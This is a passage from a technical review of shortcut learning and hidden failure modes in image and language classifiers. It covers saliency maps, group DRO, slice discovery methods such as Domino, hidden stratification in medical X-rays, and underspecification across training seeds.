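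Differences in positioning were similar in the American and Spanish collections, so this shortcut kept working on the external test. Testing at other hospitals is valuable, but a network can still do well there partly by using a shortcut that the hospitals share. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

Later researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data instead of the network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detector networks that each respond to only one kind of difference between images, such as sharpness. If such a network can tell the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an early public collection by computer scientists, contained shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, but three collections curated by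 medical professionals did not. The method can find only the kinds of shortcut that someone has thought to build a detector for.

### What a saliency map computes

DeGrave and colleagues found the markers with saliency maps, which colour each part of a picture by its importance for the network's answer. The simplest version uses a gradient, much as an adversarial attack does. If $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class *c*, the importance of pixel value $x_i$ is

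$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

or how quickly the score would change if that value moved a little. Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the score itself among the pixels. It works backwards from the output, and each unit in the network passes its share down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The shares of all the pixels add up to the score.

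In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used such maps to find a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the arithmetic.

Each map covers only one picture, and a shortcut may be missing from most pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, a program that groups thousands of maps by similarity for a person to examine. When Delzer and Bender tried it on five tasks, it worked reliably only on the simplest, where the shortcut was the brightness of the background. In a task about hair colour, where the shortcut was the person's sex, it grouped the photographs by background colour. In one set of tissue images, it picked out images with a black bar across them but missed the colour cast that revealed the hospital.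 Delzer and Bender had deliberately made the task hard by including very few images in which the shortcut failed.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspects

A persuasive map, such as one that highlights a copyright tag, may not reflect how the network works. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in a network's upper layers and found that maps from one popular method, guided backpropagation, hardly changed.

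In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether maps would help a tester who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to the images of the youngest children. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other images switched its answer to "youngest" more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal networks that ignored the tag.

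When a tester showed a faulty network an image with the tag, the maps did highlight the tag. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical and unrelated images get nearly 0. Maps from the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, no method revealed it reliably.

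A tester who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it. On these images, the maps of the faulty and normal networks were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, with scores between 0.35 and 0.39. The shortcut may therefore affect the maps even when the tag is absent, but a tester with only one network has no maps from a normal network for comparison.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds. When people saw no explanation of the network's answers, the median rating for a faulty network was 4. When they saw saliency maps, it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. The only group that rejected the network, with a median of 2, had received a warning and used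 a method that tests for a concept the user names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. For now, maps seem most useful for suggesting a possible shortcut, which the tester can then check by changing the picture, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

### Training against a known shortcut

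Once developers know the shortcut and have recorded which images it fits, they can train against it. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst instead of the average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big],$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, ℓ is the loss and $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group *g*. This is not enough by itself. A large network can memorise every training image, and then the loss is close to zero in all groups and there is no worst group left to improve. The method works much better if something prevents memorisation, such as a strong penalty on large weights or stopping the training early. The table shows the results for Waterbirds.

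| Setting | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the training data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

In the last row, the two networks have almost the same average accuracy, but one gets nearly all images in its worst group wrong and the other gets most of them right. With ordinary training, preventing memorisation lowered accuracy on the rare groups because the network then relied even more on the background.

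*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) applies a similar idea to detecting pneumonia. It describes a network trained to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or from back to front. This network did better than an ordinary one on data from other hospitals.

### Choosing a method with two images

Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings using validation images, a separate set for comparing versions of a network. Half of each kind of bird in that set was on the wrong background. Developers who don't know about a shortcut will rarely have a validation set balanced this way, so Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under harsher conditions. Most of their tests used 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the shortcut failed for only 2% of the images in one or both classes. Each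 rare group therefore had eight training images and two validation images.

Before correction, one network for detecting cancer in tissue images scored 99.0% on the validation set but only 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers from all four groups.

Averaging the four groups' accuracies is supposed to expose this, but a group with two images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, so each of those images moves the average by 12.5 points. The cancer network got both images in one rare group right and both in the other wrong, so its average was 75%, about 20 points too high. For most of the methods, the researchers used this average to choose the settings and decide when to stop training, so one image classified correctly by chance could determine which version they kept. One method reached 79.6% on the simplest task with the true group labels and 86.8% with nearly identical labels from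 SpRAy. Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups are the most likely reason for such fluctuations.

The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which had the best average in six of nine tests. It alters images until the network changes its answer, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. This result needs some caution because Bender helped to develop the method. The method also had help that the others lacked, since its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. It brought no improvement in one of the cancer tests.

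### Correcting without group labels

Kumar's method needs no group labels. It starts from a fully trained network and blurs each training image enough to remove fine detail but not the broad shapes and colours. If the network's answer changes, the method flags the image. Kumar reasons that the network handles most images with a general rule that still works after blurring, but has memorised the exceptions one by one, and blurring easily changes memorised answers.

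On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the birds on the wrong background, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Only 169 of the 462 flagged images showed a bird on the wrong background, but the false flags did little harm. Kumar then trained a new network that saw flagged and unflagged images of each kind of bird equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. It reached 85.8% when he used the true group labels to balance the training.

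This result comes from one run on one dataset with one strength of blur. Waterbirds may also suit the method unusually well. Blurring removes the details of a bird but leaves the colour of the sea or forest behind it, so the network may rely on the background. If the shortcut were a fine detail, such as a small hospital tag, blurring might remove the shortcut instead and flag the wrong images.

Correcting a shortcut can also lower average accuracy. If each group of pictures were as common as in the training set, Kumar's ordinary network would average 97.0%, and the one balanced with true labels 95.3%. By my calculation from the accuracy for each group, the balanced network is more accurate overall only if more than about 14% of the pictures have the wrong background. Developers who don't know where their network will be used can't tell which of the two will make fewer errors.

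*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is always some group whose omission from the list of known groups makes group DRO either no better than ordinary training or potentially worse for that group. The paper also proposes a method that doesn't need a list of groups. It gives more weight to images for which the network assigned a low probability to the correct label, then makes a small correction to the network's scores. This method had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. Its gain over ordinary training was 6.1 points on intensive-care records but only 0.9 points on a registry of heart patients, where two older methods did substantially worse than ordinary training.

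## Can failing groups be found when nobody has labelled them?

Most methods for correcting a shortcut need a record of which examples it affects, and often no such record exists. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, has a label for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors usually treat the condition by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. Many of the X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show patients who already had a drain, but the labels don't identify which ones.

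*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain, and then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so they dominated the overall figure. The network was therefore least reliable for the patients who most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless.

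In this problem, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call hidden stratification, one label covers several kinds of case and nobody has recorded which kind each case is. It can occur without a shortcut. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

Specialists can list the important kinds of case in advance and label the test set accordingly, but they will miss any kind they don't think of. They can also look through the errors, as the radiologist did, but a rare kind of case may cause too few errors for anyone to notice a pattern. Grouping cases by attributes the hospital records, such as age and sex, doesn't always help either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the failures that matter to doctors often occur in groups that these attributes don't identify.

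### Too many groups to check

Suppose testers have recorded ten yes-or-no attributes for every image, such as whether the patient is over 60 and whether there is a pacemaker. They can define a group by requiring a "yes", requiring a "no", or ignoring the answer for each attribute. This gives $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ groups, excluding the definition that ignores all ten attributes and so covers the whole test set. If they fix all ten attributes, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, so a test set of 10,000 images spread evenly over them has about ten images for each.

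Ten images are too few to judge a group. If the classifier is really 95% accurate on each of the 1,024 combinations, the chance of three or more errors in ten images is about 1.2%, so around 12 combinations would appear to be 70% accurate or worse by chance. A combination that really is 70% accurate would have a 38% chance of showing no more than two errors.

Significance tests don't solve this. At the usual level of 0.05, testing all 59,048 groups could produce nearly 3,000 false alarms for a classifier with no weak group at all. A strict correction for the number of tests lowers the level to about 0.00000085. A group of ten images would then need at least seven errors to count as significant, and a group with a true accuracy of 70% would have that many about 1% of the time.

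A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to comparisons between groups. The tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and flags the first *k* groups. With α = 0.05, on average at most about one flag in 20 should be false, if the procedure's assumptions hold.

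*meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for such comparisons, warns against looking at the results first and then testing only the groups that look bad. The test would assume that a group was chosen in advance, when it was actually chosen for its errors. Testers can avoid this by searching one part of the data and testing the few worst-looking groups on another, though this makes small groups even smaller. For language models, *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) proposes comparing suspicious groups with artificial decoys instead.

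### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery programs look for clusters of similar inputs on which the classifier does badly, and they don't need recorded attributes to do so. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed one of the best known, Domino, for images and medical data.

Domino first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. CLIP gives an image and a phrase similar embeddings if they match, so the embedding of a photograph of a dog in snow is close to that of the phrase "a dog in snow".

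The program then sorts the images into clusters, using the embedding $z_i$ of each image, its correct label $y_i$ and the classifier's prediction $\hat{y}_i$. It assumes that each cluster $S_j$ has its own typical embedding and its own mix of labels and predictions, and adjusts these to maximise

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

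The larger γ is, the more the method favours clusters in which the classifier makes the same kind of error over clusters of images that look alike. On chest X-rays, one cluster might contain similar images that are mostly labelled "collapsed lung" but classified as "healthy".

The next step is to rank the clusters by error, so that a person can start with the worst. PlaneSpot, a later method, ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which keeps tiny clusters from filling the top of the list.

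Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class. The difference should represent what sets these images apart from the rest of their class. Domino compares this difference with the embeddings of thousands of phrases and returns the closest phrase.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino by setting up 1,235 tasks, each with a known slice where the classifier did badly. Some slices were rare in the training data, some broke a correlation that held elsewhere, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

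For slices that broke a correlation, a much simpler program that only sorted images by correct label and prediction did better than Domino's clustering. Sorting this way puts all the collapsed lungs a network missed in one group, and if the network relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, that group will consist largely of lungs without drains.

Clustering can find a failing group only if the embedding represents the feature that causes the errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that networks learn to ignore irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a machine takes an image. If such a difference causes errors, the embedding may not represent it, and clustering would then miss the failing group.

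Slice discovery can also help explain a gap in accuracy between recorded groups. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used it on networks that detect collapsed lungs less accurately in one sex than in the other. The clusters pointed to chest drains, which were not equally common in men and women. When the researchers balanced the data by drains, the difference between the sexes was no longer significant. Drains seem to account for much of the gap, though some of it may remain.

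### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested slice discovery on a large medical dataset with unusually rich records. They trained a network on 178,684 chest X-rays to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They then used a separate set of 22,263 X-rays to train a simplified version of Domino to sort images into 15 groups, a number fixed in advance. They measured the network's performance on each group using another 22,281 X-rays. The simplified version doesn't use the correct labels to sort images, so a hospital could also apply it to new patients.

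The discovered groups ranged in size from 223 to 4,354 images. Across them, accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, sensitivity from 0.10 to 0.98 and AUROC from 0.67 to 0.89. Performance varied less across groups based on recorded attributes, such as sex, age, race and the angle of the X-ray. Accuracy in these groups was between 0.80 and 0.94, AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, and sensitivity between 0.39 and 0.60. After a strict correction for multiple tests, accuracy in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images. The table shows six of the discovered groups.

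| Group | Main associations | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, back-to-front view, pacemakers, Pacific Islanders | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, positive predictions, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
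| A0 | Men, high body mass index (BMI) | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A6 | Unknown | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A7 | Back-to-front view, otherwise unknown | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

The wide range in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the share of patients with an enlarged heart varied from 8% to 61% between the discovered groups. If *p* is this share, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - p) \times \text{specificity}.$$

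If the network had its overall sensitivity of 0.47 and specificity of 0.94 in every group, its accuracy would be 0.90 in a group where 8% have the condition and 0.65 in one where 61% do. Differences in how common the condition is could therefore produce most of the range in accuracy. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about comparisons between demographic groups, and addresses it by sampling the same mix of diagnoses and labels for each group.

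Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that disease rates affect accuracy, but note that the groups also differed in sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, which don't depend directly on those rates. However, the sorting program used the network's own predictions, which can create large differences in these measures too. In A5, the network predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone. Any group like that must have sensitivity close to 1 and specificity close to 0, whatever the patients have in common. Its accuracy is then roughly the share of positive predictions that are right. Based on the overall figures, this share is about 58% across the whole test set, so the 61% in A5 is not unusual.

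A5 accounts for much of the contrast with recorded attributes. Without it, accuracy varies by 16 percentage points across the discovered groups, compared with 14 across the recorded ones. A5 was also the only group whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining images. That difference may also be partly an effect of the sorting, because patients who all have high scores are harder to rank.

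The network found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in A0. Bissoto and colleagues characterise this group as men with a high BMI, and suggest that such patients see a specialist instead. But when patients were grouped by recorded sex or BMI, sensitivity was 0.48 for men and 0.47 for those with a BMI over 40, about the same as for everyone. The combination may be worse than either attribute alone, but testing that would require measuring sensitivity for all men with a high BMI, including those the program hadn't put in A0.

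Seven of the 15 descriptions include the word "unknown". Groups A4 and A14 had similar profiles, and both contained many images with support devices, yet the network's sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points between them. An unrecorded factor may explain the gap, though the sensitivity for A4 is very uncertain (0.39, plus or minus 0.18). Bissoto and colleagues recommend showing such groups to specialists and, if they find no explanation, still treating the network's answers on those groups with caution.

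When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, the gaps were about as large, but the groups were different. Four were now associated with lung diseases, compared with none before, and the link with BMI disappeared. The 15 groups therefore depend partly on the chosen embedding. In a simpler test with known groups, the researchers added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to some X-rays, and the program separated all four combinations of the two. But they had made both marks strong shortcuts, which should be easier to find than most natural ones.

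They also retrained the network with group DRO to do better on one discovered group, A10, because it contained many patients with pacemakers. The network's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

### Concepts and medical reports

Newer methods try to explain the clusters better. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that first predicts a list of concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes the label from these predictions alone. If the label is wrong, the network either got a concept wrong or drew the wrong conclusion from correct concepts. CB-SLICE takes the misclassified images, finds the concepts whose correction would change the answers most, and clusters the images by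 their predictions for these concepts.

On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, it found landbirds that the network had called waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds. In a task about adding two handwritten digits, it found that the network regularly read a 3 on the right as a 2, a weakness the researchers hadn't deliberately introduced.

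The usual measure of success is precision at 10, the share of a cluster's ten most typical images that belong to the known slice. On Waterbirds, with one training method, CB-SLICE scored 0.83 and Domino 0.62. But a cluster's ten most typical images can match the slice much better than the rest of the cluster does. In the same test, only 24% of all the images in Domino's best-matching clusters belonged to the known slices, compared with 76% for CB-SLICE. This difference is probably partly because CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified images, while Domino includes correctly classified ones.

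CB-SLICE needs someone to supply the concepts and label the training images with them. For Waterbirds, there were 112 concepts for parts of birds, plus the background. If a hospital tag caused the errors but wasn't among the concepts, the method couldn't identify it.

Hospitals often have another source of descriptions, because radiologists write a report on each X-ray. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, added these reports, along with recorded details of the image, to Domino's embeddings. Their program explains a cluster by looking for words that are more common in the reports of misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. The table gives the precision at 10 for three kinds of planted slice. The last row is the share of all misclassified images that belong to the slice.

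| Information used | Broken correlation | Rare in training | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Images, reports and recorded details | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Reports and recorded details | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Recorded details only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| No clustering | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The 0.91 result arose because the rare slice consisted of X-rays taken from the side, and the angle was one of the recorded details. For slices with wrong labels, only half of the combinations that Liu and colleagues tried did better than no clustering. With recorded details alone, more than half of the runs produced no usable cluster. Each planted slice also made up 20% of the test set, but most unnoticed slices are probably much rarer.

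A program can also start with descriptions instead of clusters. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that locate objects in pictures. A language model generates descriptions of conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". A second model scores how well each object fits a description, and the program checks whether errors become more common as the fit improves. This produces readable explanations, but the check uses the steepest trend in any stretch of the data, so some descriptions will pass by luck.

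### What people make of a cluster

Before developers can act on a cluster, someone usually has to work out what its pictures have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, gave this task to 15 computer science students, using everyday photographs in which a network had to find objects such as trains and broccoli. For each cluster, a student looked at 20 pictures and described a group of pictures on which the network seemed to do badly. The researchers then collected other pictures that matched the description. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on typical pictures of the object.

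The researchers found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Of those checked, 73% were correct when the students had seen a cluster from Domino, 49% when they had seen one from PlaneSpot, and 35% when they had seen a random selection of the network's errors. Only Domino's advantage over the random selection was statistically significant. Some descriptions were probably misjudged, because the researchers checked each one on as few as 15 pictures.

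A cluster that looked convincing was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the student's description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all clusters from the two programs. Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only 25% of the clusters.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how a convincing cluster can mislead. Suppose a network correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A program that searches for errors may return only the other 10%. Everyone who looks at this cluster will agree that it shows zebras with people, and may conclude that the network always fails on such pictures. Testing the network on new pictures of zebras with people would quickly correct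 the mistake, so a description from slice discovery is best treated as a guess to test on fresh data.

### Slices that the search misses

Testing a description can expose a false alarm, but it can't reveal a slice the program missed. To measure how many slices a program misses, researchers need to know all of a network's weaknesses, which is practically impossible with real photographs. Plumb and colleagues therefore created artificial pictures of simple shapes and deliberately mislabelled certain kinds in training, so the network got almost all of them wrong. They then tried something similar with real photographs. The table shows the average share of planted slices each program found.

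| Program | Artificial pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

The results on photographs were much worse, even though Plumb and colleagues used a more lenient definition of success there. PlaneSpot is their own method, so its lead should be treated with some caution. The programs found a smaller share of the slices when a network had several, often because they merged two slices into one cluster. Most also did worse on narrowly defined slices, such as elephants with people, than on broader ones, such as all zebras. A network in real use may well have many weaknesses, some of them narrow, so these discovery rates could be too optimistic. It is also unclear whether natural slices resemble those that researchers create by mislabelling.

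One way to get a firmer result is to test a claim about all groups at once. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a test of the claim that performance *V* is at least *q* in every group *S* that makes up at least a share ε of the data:

$$V(S) \ge q \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with share at least } \varepsilon.$$

The test can show that some group falls below *q* without identifying the worst one. But failing to find evidence against the claim doesn't prove it, and the claim doesn't cover groups smaller than ε. If any collection of images counted as a group, the classifier's errors would form one with an accuracy of zero. Testers therefore have to restrict the claim to groups with something meaningful in common, and no formula fully defines "meaningful".

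Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers "a false sense of security" if their network still fails on slices it didn't find. Some slices may not even appear in the data. If a slice makes up a share *w* of all inputs, the chance that a random test set of *n* images contains none of it is

$$(1 - w)^n.$$

If a slice makes up one input in 10,000, a test set of 10,000 images has about a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A network that processes a million images a year will receive about 100 images from that slice.

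## Why do networks with the same accuracy behave differently?

If a slice of inputs is missing from both the training data and the test set, the benchmark score can't show whether a network handles it well or always fails on it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term underspecification for cases where the same training process can produce many different networks that do equally well on the benchmark. An arbitrary detail, such as the random values a network starts with, can then determine which one the developer gets.

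Suppose that in a collection of bird photographs, every waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land. Let *s* be +1 if the bird has the shape of a waterbird and −1 if it has the shape of a landbird, and let *b* be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. A very small network gives these cues the weights *u* and *v*, and answers "waterbird" if

$$u s + v b > 0.$$

In every photograph, the shape cue *s* equals the background cue *b*, so any weights *u* and *v* with a positive sum give 100% accuracy. One classifier might use only the shape (*u* = 1, *v* = 0) and another only the background (*u* = 0, *v* = 1). They give different answers only when the cues conflict, as with a duck on grass. In that case *b* = −*s*, so the total *us* + *vb* equals (*u* − *v*)*s*, and the network is right only if *u* is larger than *v*.

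Training can't change which weight is larger. The two cues always have the same value, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and *u* − *v* stays at its random initial value. About half of all training runs therefore produce a network that gets every duck on grass right, and the rest produce one that gets them all wrong. In real networks the split is rarely even, because some cues are easier to learn than others.

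D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves benchmark accuracy. In those cases, training pushes every network towards the shortcut, so retraining gives a network with the same fault. With underspecification, retraining can give a network with a different fault or none. A developer can therefore learn something about the cause of a failure by retraining the network several times and checking whether the fault recurs.

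### Networks that differ only in their random start

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on another large image collection. They tested the copies on photographs with several kinds of damage, each at its strongest level, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual settings and positions. The standard deviations in the table show how much accuracy varied between copies, in percentage points.

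| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

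The accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the results followed a normal distribution, the best and worst copies would typically be about ten points apart on pixelated images. Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of which copies would do best on pixelated ones. But pixelation also lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, so most of the drop was common to all the copies and had little to do with the seed.

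Copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on ObjectNet, but two copies gave different answers for 51% of the images on average. They differed on 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Some of the disagreement on ObjectNet is unimportant, because the copies were wrong about three quarters of the images and often made different mistakes.

The team ran similar experiments on two medical systems designed for real use. One detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from retinal photographs. The ten copies were trained on photographs from four types of camera, and their AUROC varied more from copy to copy on a fifth type than on the ordinary test set. The new camera had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but a statistical test that allowed for the smaller sample still found a difference (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies showed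 almost the same relation between confidence scores and actual disease on the familiar cameras, but clearly different relations on the new one.

The other system identifies skin conditions. D'Amour and colleagues compared how accurate ten copies of it were on each skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). They shuffled the skin types among the images to estimate how much variation chance would produce. For type IV (798 images), the copies' accuracy varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.03). For type II (437 images), the variation was consistent with chance (p = 0.29), as it was for types III and V. One p-value of 0.03 among four is weak evidence, and the researchers call these results exploratory. If the effect is real, an audit of accuracy by skin type applies only to the copy tested, because retraining could change the result.

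### One hundred training runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language network BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pre-trained BERT, and the runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small final layer. Accuracy on the benchmark ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%.

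They then used a test designed to catch the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows from any other that contains all its words. In each example below, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and guessing would be right half the time.

| Sentence structure | Example | Worst run | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
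| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. → The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. → The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. → The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. → The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

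All 100 networks failed on passive sentences (the last row), so retraining wouldn't help there. On the other structures, results varied widely between runs, but even the best runs were only moderately better than guessing.

McCoy and colleagues think that training can reach many different solutions with equally low training loss, and that small chance differences between runs determine which one a network reaches. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the better and worse of these 100 networks lie in separate "basins", regions of low loss separated by higher loss.

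D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five versions of a larger BERT, which they had pre-trained from different seeds, and found that the pre-training seed mattered too. They also trained these versions to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was always between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the networks differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between their answers and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

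### How much of the difference is luck

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, found that training many networks and keeping the one with the highest benchmark score mostly selects for luck. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. But when Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

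Suppose a share $\varepsilon_i$ of all training runs gets image *i* wrong, and a network's error on one image has no bearing on its errors on others. Over *n* test images, the variance of accuracy between runs is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited number of similar images would have a standard deviation between runs of only 0.033 points.

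The real differences between networks are larger when the test data differ from the training data. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.034 points on images like those in training but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Jordan doesn't know why. Some training procedures are also unstable, so they produce larger differences even when the test data resemble the training data. For a large version of BERT trained on a small set of sentence pairs, the estimate was 2.08 points.

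### What this means for claims about medical networks

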